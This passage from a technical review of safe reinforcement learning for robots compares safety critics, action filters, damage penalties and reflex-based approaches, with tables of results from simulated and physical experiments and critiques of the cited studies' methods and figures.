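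The last row shows a problem with safe completion as a measure. Every successful run was free of damage, so the success and safe completion percentages match, yet average health was only 29. The damage must have happened in the 80% of runs that failed. A robot that breaks a plate and doesn't finish the task gets the same safe completion score as one that stands still, so a fair test also has to report damage in failed runs.

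The samples are also small. Balaji and colleagues report 30 runs per task, but all the percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 runs better. With 25 runs, 4% is a single safe run, and the true rate could be as high as 20%, still far below 92%.

### Safety filters on walking robots

Zhang and colleagues also evaluate policies after training. Their method, FAITH, corrects each proposed action with a network trained on a reachability critic. They first tested it on an object that moves along a line and can only accelerate or brake. The object must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2, so the best safe behaviour is to approach the edge and stop just before it. The exact solution has a total reward of −219.4. FAITH earned −220.6 on average, and the object never crossed the edge from any starting state where crossing was avoidable.

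On the same problem, the performance of a hand-written constraint depended heavily on its model. Policies trained with a control barrier function that used the correct dynamics matched the exact solution almost perfectly. In a loose setting, a barrier function that ignored the limit on braking produced policies that crossed the edge every time.

In the main test, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of protected regions. The comparison method was a hand-written barrier function that treats the robot as a point that can change velocity instantly, with a 40 cm margin around it. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 walks with each method. The numbers of unsafe walks below are calculated from their percentages.

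| Method | Unsafe walks out of 4,096 | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 804 | 2,428 |
| Barrier function, cautious setting | 2 | 2,182 |
| Barrier function, looser setting | 12 | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 2 | 2,365 |

FAITH earned 8% more reward than the barrier function at equal safety, a modest gain for a method that needs a learned critic, a backup actor and a correction network. But the barrier function was easy to write here because the protected regions have simple shapes and the robot can always stop.

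In a harder version, each run starts with a push to the robot. Without a filter, 22% of runs were safe. FAITH raised this to 85.5%, and the most cautious barrier function raised it to 84.5%. With 4,096 runs each, this difference could be due to chance. FAITH also earned about 30% less reward than the barrier function because it let the robot fall over, away from the protected region. The study doesn't count a fall as harm, so a designer who wanted to prevent damage to the robot from falls would have to define harm differently.

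*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure. How far ahead the critic predicts is therefore set by $H$ instead of a safety discount. As with the fear radius, the labels come directly from recorded runs. Failures near the end of the window count for less in training, because it is less certain that the present state caused them. Ju and colleagues train five critics and average the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions.

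Their filter doesn't sample alternative actions. It requires, much like a control barrier function, that the safety score not fall too fast towards its threshold. If the score falls short of this requirement by an amount $d$, the filter changes the motor command by

$$\Delta u = \frac{d}{\|g\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; g ,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the score with respect to the command, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the five critics, and $\lambda_s$ is a constant, set to 1,000. For a single motor with a slope of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.1, the command changes by 0.2. Disagreement makes the correction smaller. At this setting it matters only where the slope is close to zero, and there it prevents enormous corrections based on a critic that barely responds to the command.

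Ju and colleagues tested the robot with random errors in its commands and with sudden pushes. They compared the receding-horizon critic with plain PPO and with PPO plus a learned barrier function that looks one step ahead. Plain PPO failed almost every time once command errors became moderately frequent. Both filters greatly reduced failures, and the receding-horizon critic generally had the highest success rate. The paper reports these results only as curves.

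A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise among those tested. A horizon of 50 steps made the critic harder to train and too cautious, which lowered rewards and sometimes the success rate. This matches the trade-off in the safety discount, where looking too far ahead makes everything seem dangerous. But it isn't clear which horizon produced the main results, because the published settings give a horizon of 5.

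Ju and colleagues compared their critic with a fall predictor trained in the style of SafeFall, an earlier system that switches to a protective falling policy. On flat ground, their critic warned of a failure 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for the other predictor. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes instead of 17%, but raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes instead of 2%. They consider this a good trade-off, and it probably is for a filter that only adjusts the command slightly. However, the paper reports an accuracy of 62%, while error rates of 8% and 7% imply about 92%, so at least one of these figures must measure something other than its stated definition.

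### Critic or penalty

A robot trained with a damage penalty can learn to avoid actions that lead to damage later, because the ordinary critic carries the penalty back to earlier steps just as a safety critic carries back the failure signal. This is how the plate policy of Balaji and colleagues could learn to lower the plate before letting go. A separate safety critic therefore needs another justification, such as the ability to block an action before the policy has learned to avoid it.

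Three of the studies above compare a safety critic with a damage penalty. Balaji and colleagues tested a penalty but no critic, and Ju and colleagues did not include a damage penalty in their comparisons. Of the three, the comparison by Bharadhwaj and colleagues is the least informative. They report much lower failure rates with the critic than with the penalty, but they give only one penalty weight, 10, for tasks as different as pushing a block and walking. That weight may be far too small for one task and too large for another.

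Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each domain, and Recovery RL still did better. But the penalty method learned only from its own failures, while every method with a safety critic also trained on recorded failures. Since the recordings made such a difference to Recovery RL, they could account for much of its lead. A fairer test, which none of these studies included, would give the penalty method the same recordings, with the penalty applied to their rewards, so that its ordinary critic could learn about danger before the task began.

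The Recovery RL experiment is more informative about how to use a critic. Four of the other methods used the same critic, trained on the same recordings, to adjust the policy's training, and one of them, SQRL, also filtered actions. Recovery RL beat all four, at least in the version that plans ahead. Handing control to a separate recovery policy therefore prevented violations that the other uses of the critic did not.

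Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with penalties of several weights on the line problem and on a standard task in which a simulated car earns reward by driving in a circle near a boundary. They trained each method three times and tested the safest of the last three saved versions. In both tasks, FAITH had no violations from starting states where safety was possible. On the line, the penalty showed the usual trade-off between safety and reward, and in the car task every other method had some violations. However, when the object started too fast to stop before the edge, a penalty weight of 100 kept the worst overshoot as small as FAITH did.

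A safety critic doesn't remove the need to choose a weight. FAITH's correction network balances staying close to the proposed action against lowering the predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on harm:

| Weight on predicted harm | Safe runs, line problem | Safe runs, car task | Reward, car task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual | 0.01% | 95.3% | 19.0 |
| Half | 99.99% | 99.5% | 18.5 |
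| Usual | 100% | 100% | 19.2 |
| Double | 100% | 100% | 17.9 |

Too low a weight was disastrous on the line task, but too high a weight hurt performance only slightly, so a designer can choose a high one. The harm term vanishes once the critic predicts that an action is safe, so raising its weight doesn't push the robot further from the edge. A penalty on actual violations is also zero inside the safe region, but a policy that is still learning acts partly at random. Near the edge it keeps incurring the penalty by accident, so it probably stays further away as the weight rises. The critic's tolerance of high weights seems a better argument for it than the raw scores, though the evidence comes from only two small tasks. Zhang and colleagues left the penalty out of the humanoid tests, saying that it performed poorly there, but gave no numbers.

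The critic also did better in the block experiment described earlier, where the learned filter of Nakamura and colleagues toppled fewer blocks than a policy trained with a penalty. So the critic usually wins these comparisons, but in each case the researchers had designed the method with the critic, and none of the studies gave the penalty method an equal chance. The case for a critic is stronger for harm during learning, because a penalty changes behaviour only after the robot has incurred it. A penalty may be enough for a finished policy in a task with an easy safe option, like moving the cup.

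### Conditions that hold only in simulation

After a failure in a simulator, the next episode starts at once with an undamaged robot. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but it also affects what researchers measure. The two studies from 2020 count failures during training because their methods were meant for robots that learn in the real world. None of the three studies from 2026 limits or totals the harm done in training. FAITH's critic learns from a large store of earlier violations, so these low failure rates don't show that a robot could learn the same behaviour without first doing a lot of damage.

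The failure indicator is also perfect, because the simulator records the exact position of every object. A real sensor that wrongly reported a failure once in 1,000 steps would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of 500-step episodes. A robot that never failed would still appear to far exceed a 3% limit, and the critic would overestimate the risk of ordinary states. Missed failures can be worse. If the sensor misses one fall in ten at random, the critic's estimates are about 10% too low, which a stricter threshold can correct. But if the sensor misses every bottle that falls behind the furniture, the critic learns to rate pushing bottles off the back of a shelf as safe.

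The tasks are few, and the researchers who designed them also designed the methods being tested. Harm nearly always means a collision, a fall, a toppled block or a crossed boundary, except in the household tasks of Balaji and colleagues, which involve heat and liquid. Each group also measures safety differently, so a twentyfold ratio, a safe completion rate and a share of safe walks can't be ranked against one another. A high score can also cover very little. The humanoid of Zhang and colleagues kept out of protected regions in 99.95% of its walks, but those regions are flat shapes on the floor that extend upwards without limit, so the figure doesn't cover a person who leans forward and reaches for the robot's arm.

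## Experiments on states, tasks and dynamics the critic has not seen

Most of the simulations above tested a critic on the same tasks, and in the same simulator, that supplied its training data. A robot in use will eventually meet something else. Four kinds of novelty cause different problems:

| What is new | Example | Why the critic may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States | Someone has moved the shelf, or the cup is now a wine glass | No recorded step resembles the situation |
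| Actions in known states | The robot swings faster past the same shelf | The records contain the situation but not the movement |
| The task | The robot now earns more reward for speed | The policy goes to different places and behaves differently once there |
| The dynamics | The cup is heavier than it looks | The records contain the situation and the movement, but the outcome has changed |

A new task usually leads to new states and actions. For example, a robot rewarded for speed will try faster movements. Changed dynamics are the hardest to notice, because the sensor readings and motor command can match thousands of recorded steps, leaving nothing unusual in the critic's input until the outcome differs.

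The conservative loss acts directly only on untried actions in known states, and SQRL's proof simply assumes that practice covered every state and action.

### Why the errors are not random

Even if a critic overrates unfamiliar actions as often as it underrates them, its errors don't cancel out, because the robot doesn't choose its actions at random.

Suppose a robot evaluates 100 untried movements, each with a true risk of 0.2. The critic's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each movement has about a 2% chance of an estimate below a threshold of 0.1, but if the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 estimates falls below it. If the robot picks the movement with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.075 on average, while the true risk is still 0.2.

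A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so the effect on randomly sampled candidates is probably smaller than this. But training can make the effect larger, because it moves the policy towards actions with high reward and low predicted risk. If the critic underestimates the risk of fast swings near the shelf, the policy learns to make them because they bring more reward and no penalty. A recovery policy has the same weakness, since it is trained to choose actions with the lowest predicted risk.

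The filter also affects which errors the robot can correct. Suppose an action breaks the cup 2% of the time, and the threshold is 0.05. In ten attempts there is an 18% chance of at least one breakage, which would raise the estimate to about 0.1 or more. The filter then blocks the action, so the robot makes no further attempts that could lower the estimate. An action that breaks the cup 10% of the time has a 35% chance of causing no breakage in ten attempts. If it causes none, the critic rates it as harmless, and the robot goes on using it until it breaks a cup. Experience therefore corrects missed dangers, though only after some harm, and leaves many false alarms in place.

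A good filter also leaves the critic few recent failures to learn from, so if the robot later has to carry a taller cup, nothing in the data shows the new boundary between safe and unsafe behavior.

### SQRL's transfer tests

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a critic trained during practice still helps when a simulated robot learns a changed version of the task.

In the navigation task, the agent can reach the goal directly across a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. Random noise disturbs every movement. In the walking task, a four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. In a variant, the target speed stayed the same but the friction under its feet rose by 25%. In the third task, a five-fingered hand practised turning a cube 90 degrees in each of four directions, then had to turn it 135 degrees without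 dropping it.

| Task | Change after practice | With the safety critic | Same learner without the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | None described | Fell about 1% of the time | Fell more often |
| Faster walking | Target speed up 33% | Fell about 5% of the time | Fell about three times as often |
| Walking with more grip | Foot friction up 25% | Reported to work, without a separate failure rate | No separate failure rate |
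| Cube | An extra eighth turn | Fewest drops of any method, but weaker performance | More drops, better performance |

The critic also made learning steadier. Without it, performance repeatedly dropped sharply when the robot tried a new way of moving and fell, which ended the episode early.

These are good results for fairly small changes. The robot, the simulator and the definition of failure stayed the same. A robot learning to walk at 0.3 metres per second, with training that encourages varied movement, has probably moved at 0.4 briefly, so the faster task may have contained few entirely new states. The fixed friction test only increased the grip, which probably makes slipping less likely, whereas a wet floor would make it more likely. Srinivasan and colleagues also varied the friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs at random, and they report that the robot could still learn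 safely.

The cube task probably went furthest beyond the training data, and the critic was too cautious on it. Too much caution is better than too little, but one task can't show that a critic will usually err that way.

A 5% fall rate is still high for a real machine. Learning the faster gait took 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps each. If the rate is per episode, the robot fell at least 50 times.

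### Disagreement among several critics

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train several critics on the same records, each from different starting weights. Their estimates will be close where there are many records, because they are all fitted to the same outcomes, but can differ elsewhere. Five critics might estimate the risk of a familiar swing at between 0.04 and 0.06, and that of an unfamiliar one at between 0.02 and 0.6. The designer can then use the highest estimate, or average the more pessimistic ones, as Ju and colleagues do.

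Disagreement between critics shows a lack of data but doesn't measure error. Critics with the same design and the same records can all make the same mistake, such as treating a wine glass as a plastic cup. If the dynamics have changed, their risk estimates may agree closely and still be out of date.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with a method that uses pessimistic estimates from ten reward critics. That method failed more often than SQRL while learning the changed tasks. This suggests that caution about reward can't replace a separate estimate of harm, but the comparison didn't test an ensemble of safety critics.

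### Adding caution only where the critic is unsure

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics raise their estimates too widely. A policy then can't tell a dangerous region from one that is merely unfamiliar, and it gets little guidance on how to improve. Their Uncertain Safety Critic varies the strength of the conservative push with the critic's uncertainty about each recorded step:

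$$u(s,a) = g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top} + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's estimate for that step with respect to the critic's weights. The sum runs over a batch of recorded steps, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. $u$ is high when few estimates in the batch depend on the same weights as the estimate for that step.

Suppose a critic has just two weights, one for plastic cups and one for glasses, and a batch contains 100 cup steps and one glass step. Ignoring $\delta$, $u$ is 0.01 for a cup and 1 for the glass. The method multiplies the conservative push by $\log(1+u)$, so the push is about 70 times stronger for the glass. It also doubles the push if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

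A second stage tries to reduce the uncertainty, since more caution doesn't supply the missing knowledge. It takes the recorded steps with the most uncertain estimates and moves each estimate towards a weighted average of the costs of the nearest steps that are less uncertain. This works if cost changes smoothly, but if a narrow danger lies between two safe positions, the average will make it look safe.

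The published formulas don't entirely match the explanation. The sign of the conservative term would lower the estimates for untried actions instead of raising them, which is presumably a misprint. The second stage averages the costs of single steps, although the critic is supposed to predict all future cost.

Bethell and colleagues report that their method reduces safety violations by about 40% compared with a learner that has no safety mechanism, in a task where a simulated car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The average cost during training was 9.50 for that learner and 6.02 for their method. An ordinary conservative critic lowered it further, to 5.57, but earned less reward.

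They also ran each trained policy ten times. The cost limit in all three tasks below is 5.

| Task | Ordinary safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among 20 hazards | Cost 31.2, success 100% | Cost 27.0, success 100% | Cost 20.3, success 100% |
| Press a button, 8 hazards | Cost 0, success 50% | Cost 7.9, success 70% | Cost 15.9, success 100% |
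| Press a button, 14 hazards | Cost 0, success 0% | Cost 14.1, success 80% | Cost 13.6, success 100% |

The new critic helped mainly with finishing the task. It didn't keep the average cost within the limit in any of these three tasks, and costs varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. In the hardest task, the car with the ordinary critic never pressed the right button, so that critic's zeros are not a success either.

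The evidence is stronger on how the estimates change across the map. In the task with 20 hazards, Bethell and colleagues compared these changes with those in the true cost. The error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. In this test, conservative training gave the policy worse information about the direction of danger than ordinary training did.

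All of these tests used the training tasks with the objects in new random positions. The calculation of $u$ also covers only recorded steps, so it does not directly add caution around a kind of glass that never appears in the records.

### Predicting how many steps away the harm is

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy information about danger instead of blocking its actions. It trains a *steps-to-cost* model, which outputs a probability for each possible number of steps until harm, up to a fixed horizon. The labels come from finished episodes. If a cup hits the floor at step 41, the state at step 36 gets the label 5. The policy receives the model's probabilities as input alongside its sensor readings.

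The model learns from the robot's experience under many earlier policies, not just the current one. Mani and colleagues hope this teaches it how dangerous a state is regardless of the policy. Being in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, for example, is dangerous whoever is driving. Such knowledge should carry over to a new task.

To test this, they trained the model while a simulated robot learned to press buttons in the right order among hazards and moving obstacles. They then moved the model to a task in which the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Without further training, the old model still helped the robot learn faster and meet the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. But a model trained from scratch on the new task led to better final performance, because the hazards were distributed differently. Continuing to train the old model on the new task worked best. It matched the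 final performance of the model trained from scratch and met the cost limit sooner.

The method also helped without any transfer. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, adding the method to CPO cut drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the final reward by about 70%. In a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, and the total cost fell by about a quarter.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the model handles distant harm poorly. At the start of a long one-way track that ends at a cliff, the model rates the state as safe because the harm is many steps away, even though the robot can no longer avoid the cliff. A low safety discount has the same effect.

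### Learning from predicted futures

Nakamura and colleagues' filter works on the *latent state* of a world model, a list of numbers that the model produces by compressing camera images. Its reachability critic trains entirely on the model's predictions, so after the initial recordings it can learn about dangerous situations without causing more accidents. The filter also doesn't depend on the task, so it can check the actions of a policy it has never been paired with, or of a person operating the robot remotely.

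Nakamura and colleagues trained an SQRL-style critic in the same world model, with the same classifier of fallen blocks, and ran each version 50 times in their block task to compare the two.

| Filter | Runs with a toppled block | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| SQRL-style critic, threshold 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style critic, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 20% | 0% |

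Halving the SQRL-style critic's threshold prevented three accidents but left 33 more runs unfinished. With this stricter threshold, the robot toppled blocks in only one more run than with the latent filter, but it rarely finished.

Gaps in the world model's data can cause either missed hazards or false alarms. In the driving simulation, where the recordings covered the whole area and every action, the learned filter rated about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and about 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the recordings. Without data on right turns, the new filter wrongly rated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

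When the training data lacks failures, the critic can make the opposite error, which is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings that never showed the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe place. World models often turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking predictions, and here the familiar scenes were safe. A critic trained on such predictions learns that the area is harmless.

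The filter's own safety policy can also exploit this error. In a task described below, Seo and colleagues found that the plain latent filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and then proposed unsafe ones to escape danger.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested their filter on a physical robot with objects and a background it had not seen. The filter had learned from a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. The researchers replayed a recorded movement that spills the sweets and let the filter correct it. It prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. With the classic bag, the filter intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it.

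This test is small, but it clearly separates unfamiliar appearance from unfamiliar movement. The image encoder was trained on a large collection of other pictures, which probably helped it treat differently coloured bags alike. The part that predicts movement was trained on only one kind of bag. A filter that relies on images may therefore treat an M&Ms bag as familiar because it looks like a brown Skittles bag.

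### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues respond by making the filter avoid situations that the world model can't predict reliably. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement $u$. The safety margin becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the failure classifier's margin for latent state $z$, $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scale. The margin is negative if the robot has failed or if the disagreement is too high. The reachability critic then looks ahead for both, so the robot can turn back before it reaches an unfamiliar situation that it can't avoid.

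The measure has to distinguish a lack of knowledge from ordinary luck. A tossed coin is hard to predict even for someone who has watched a million tosses. Each network therefore predicts a range of outcomes, and $u$ is the uncertainty of all the predictions combined minus the average uncertainty of each one. For two networks that predict a single position, with means $d$ apart and the same spread $\sigma$, the formula reduces to

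$$u = \log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}\big).$$

If the means are 2 cm apart and each network predicts a spread of 1 cm, $u$ is 0.38. If each predicts a spread of 5 cm, $u$ is only 0.02 for the same 2 cm gap.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that derives a limit from held-out examples. They score each held-out recording by a value near the top of its range of disagreement, then sort the scores. With 99 recordings and a tolerance of 5%, the limit would be the 95th lowest score. A new recording of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but can't limit missed dangers in unfamiliar ones, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar conditions.

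In one test, the recordings contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The car had to stay out of the areas at the edge that those drives never entered. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures. A missed danger is an unsafe state rated as safe.

| How the filter identifies unfamiliar predictions | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement $u$, calibrated limit | 5% | 7% |
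| Disagreement $u$, limit raised by 0.3 | 57% | 2% |
| Disagreement $u$, limit lowered by 0.3 | 4% | 15% |
| Differences between the networks' average predictions | 3% | 12% |
| How familiar the predicted state looks | 44% | 1% |

The last row shows the effect of the jumping car. If the world model replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, checking whether the prediction looks familiar misses the problem. The results also depend heavily on the limit, so calibration matters.

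This test favors the method, however, because everything the recordings left out was dangerous. A filter that treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous would therefore be right in this test, which can't measure how many harmless new situations the filter would block.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model's recordings included both successes and failures. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

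| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Critic with a conservative loss (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Latent filter with disagreement $u$ | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Latent filter with differences in average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The drop in the failure rate from 30% to 20% is too large to be chance in 1,000 runs. Roughly 4 of those 10 percentage points became safe successes, and most of the rest became unfinished runs. The filter also overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the plain version. The filter in the last row failed slightly less often still, but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

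The conservative loss did slightly worse than the plain latent filter, which does not treat unfamiliar actions differently. Raising the estimates in general was therefore no substitute for identifying the unreliable predictions.

A failure rate of 20% also means that much of the problem remains unsolved. Seo and colleagues point out that a world model can be wrong even in familiar conditions. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, which rules out many cases of changed dynamics.

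### The price of pessimism

Most unfamiliar situations in a home are safe, so blocking all of them makes less sense there than in a setting where most are dangerous. If a robot meets 1,000 new situations, of which 10 are dangerous, a filter that blocks them all prevents 10 accidents and 990 harmless actions. The robot also collects no data on which situations were dangerous, because it doesn't try any of them.

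An agent can get stuck in this way even without a filter. Mani and colleagues trained one to cross a small grid-shaped island, with a penalty for stepping into the water. After some early accidents, it gave low values to every action in every cell. It learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. When they gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and crossed the island.

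The agent lacked detailed information about where the danger was, and a stricter threshold would not have provided it. Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar when they trained their critic on recent data from the filtered policy. This critic was less pessimistic than one trained without that data, and the robot earned much more reward when it moved on to the faster walking speed.

Designers often compensate for an inaccurate critic by adding a margin to the threshold. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prove that if the critic is exact, a threshold of 0 separates safe states from those where a violation is inevitable. For a simulated car with a learned critic, they chose a threshold of 67.38 by trying different settings, and the car completed every test run without a violation. But finding such a margin requires testing in the conditions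 where the robot will work, and the right margin for one car may be too small or needlessly large for another.

Getting out of this trap requires new data from situations the critic rates as doubtful. Seo and colleagues suggest using the disagreement measure to guide data collection, by rewarding the robot for reaching states that the world model can't yet predict. Disagreement among the networks would then lead a robot to avoid a wine glass during normal work but pick one up during practice, preferably a cheap one held over a cushion to limit damage.

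## Evidence from physical robots and from pain-like signals

Collecting failure data on a physical robot can damage the robot or its surroundings. Researchers have limited this damage by making failures less harmful, simulating them, or adding sensors that respond before anything breaks.

### Collisions on purpose

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, crashed a drone into objects 11,500 times. They labelled camera images from early in each flight as safe and those from just before the crash as unsafe, then trained a neural network to tell them apart. During flight, the network rated the left, middle and right of the camera image, and the drone turned when the view ahead looked unsafe. This was supervised learning, with no reward and no critic in the strict sense, but the labels work much like the fear radius of Lipton and colleagues. The experiment was possible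 because a small indoor drone can survive a crash or be repaired.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used a far more delicate machine, the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for laboratories. Its arms are fragile and expensive, and their drive cables make its movements slightly imprecise. From either of two starting positions, the robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. Its policies received only a 48-by-64-pixel image from an overhead camera.

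The critic first trained on 6,000 recorded steps in which the robot steered towards the nearest obstacle. A separate neural network classified 649 of these steps as collisions from the robot's own readings and joint positions, so the failure indicator was itself a learned estimate. Any contact the network missed would have taught the critic that touching an obstacle was safe.

On a physical robot, Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy when the critic predicts danger, had a ratio of successes to violations about three times that of the next best method. This figure is only a rough indication, because each method had three runs and Recovery RL was compared with only two others: a learner that ignored safety and one that used the same critic to adjust its training. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the successes and violations over the trials but don't state the totals. They didn't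 test a damage penalty on the robot, although it had been surprisingly effective in their simulations.

Unlike in most of the simulations, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred on this robot, so the critic had failed to flag the danger. With the robot's safety discount of 0.55, a correct critic gives a value of 0.55 to an action that is certain to cause a collision at the next step. The safety threshold was 0.05, so the critic's estimate for each colliding action must have implied at most a 9% chance of an immediate collision. Some of these collisions may have been bad luck, because the robot's cables are imprecise, but Thananjeyan and colleagues identify the critic's quality as the bottleneck.

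This happened without any deliberate distribution shift, since the staged collisions and the task used the same kind of robot, camera and obstacles. It may be because driving straight at the nearest obstacle produces few examples of grazing one on the way to a target.

In a second physical experiment, the robot had to keep its instrument out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. Recovery RL again did better than the same two comparison methods. However, entering the zone damaged nothing, so the critic learned a hand-written constraint from examples of violations.

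### Demonstrations filtered by simulated damage

Balaji and colleagues simulated the damage and then tested the resulting behaviour on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour at least 10 ml of water into a cup. Each policy imitated demonstrations by people steering a simulated robot, and the test involved neither reinforcement learning nor a safety critic.

One policy learned from demonstrations by operators who saw no damage readings. The other learned from a larger collection, after the researchers removed every episode in which any object's health fell below 95. Each policy had 10 trials per task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

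| Outcome | No damage information | Damage-filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Completed it safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% to 15% of trials, and the robot completed the tasks about as often as before. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the better policy's three unsafe trials in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

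It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the filter. The larger collection included demonstrations by operators who had watched live health bars while steering, and the comparison policy had none of these. Some of the safer behaviour may therefore come from operators taking more care because they could see what they were damaging. A fairer comparison would have trained both policies on the same collection, one with the filter and one without.

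People judged safety by eye, so they would miss a box pressed too hard against a bottle that stayed upright. The policies also received the objects' positions instead of camera images, so the test doesn't show how the policies handle objects that look unfamiliar. The Skittles experiment of Nakamura and colleagues, described earlier, is a better physical test of how policies handle such objects.

The hardware result supports using simulated damage to choose training data. It doesn't show that a critic can detect danger on a real robot, because no model was predicting harm while the arm moved.

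### Fixed reflexes

*Nociception* is the detection of stimulation that could cause damage. In animals it often comes with pain, but in the robotics work the word refers only to the detection and the response. Nociception is attractive for safe learning because the signal can arrive before the damage is complete. For example, the pressure on a cup rises before the cup breaks.

Many robots with a pain-like signal do not learn from it. In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System to Teach Robots How to Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2017) used artificial neurons to turn a collision into a train of spikes, whose frequency encodes how hard the contact is. The robot responds with one of several preset reflexes, depending on the severity. The system successfully linked touch to withdrawal, but its designers wrote the rules for both encoding the contact and choosing the reflex.

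In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) built a similar chain on a real industrial arm covered with ten pressure pads. Each pad reports a single pressure about 25 times a second, so the software can detect which pad someone touched but not where on the pad. A "pain gain" $G$ sets the strength of the response. It is zero below 6 hectopascals, rises to 0.35 at 12 and 0.675 at 16, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 20.

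The value of 0.35 comes from experiments on human withdrawal reflexes, in which the elbow bent by about 2.3° after a moderate stimulus and 6.5° after a strong one. Babayeva and colleagues chose the pressure limits by trial on this robot and say that the limits are specific to it.

They compared three reflexes. One always moved the same four joints by the same amount, wherever the touch was. One copied the human pattern, in which the joints that move depend on where the stimulus is. The third moved the touched pad straight away from the contact, at a velocity

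$$v = -v_{\max}\,G(p)\,n ,$$

where $p$ is the pressure change and $n$ is the direction in which the pad faces. Fifteen people touched the robot and compared its reactions. The uniform reflex came first for feeling safe and for seeming natural, probably because it was predictable, while people judged the third reflex the most appropriate response to a touch. These are results about how safe the robot seems. The study didn't measure whether any reflex prevented damage.

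Unlike a learned prediction, a fixed reflex needs no earlier accidents, so it works the first time a robot touches an unfamiliar object. But it can't start until there is contact, which is too late for the arm that swings a cup into the shelf. It also protects mainly the part that carries the sensor. A pressure pad on the arm may register very little when the cup in the gripper clips a shelf.

After its withdrawal reflex, Babayeva and colleagues' robot arm returns to its position before the contact and continues the task. If a shelf is in the way, the arm can keep hitting it and withdrawing indefinitely, because a collision doesn't change the next attempt.

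A safety critic could learn from the same pressure signal. Suppose a robot breaks a cup once in 1,000 carries but knocks it hard once in 20. It would need about 100,000 carries to collect 100 breakages, but only about 2,000 to collect 100 hard knocks, and it would break about 2 cups along the way instead of 100. This works only if knocks and breakages have the same causes. A cup left too close to the edge of a table may fall and break without the sensor registering a hard knock.

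Babayeva and colleagues mention a network by Feng and Zeng that models both actual and anticipated injury. Feng and Zeng evaluated it in two tasks on real robots.

### Learning from pain-like signals

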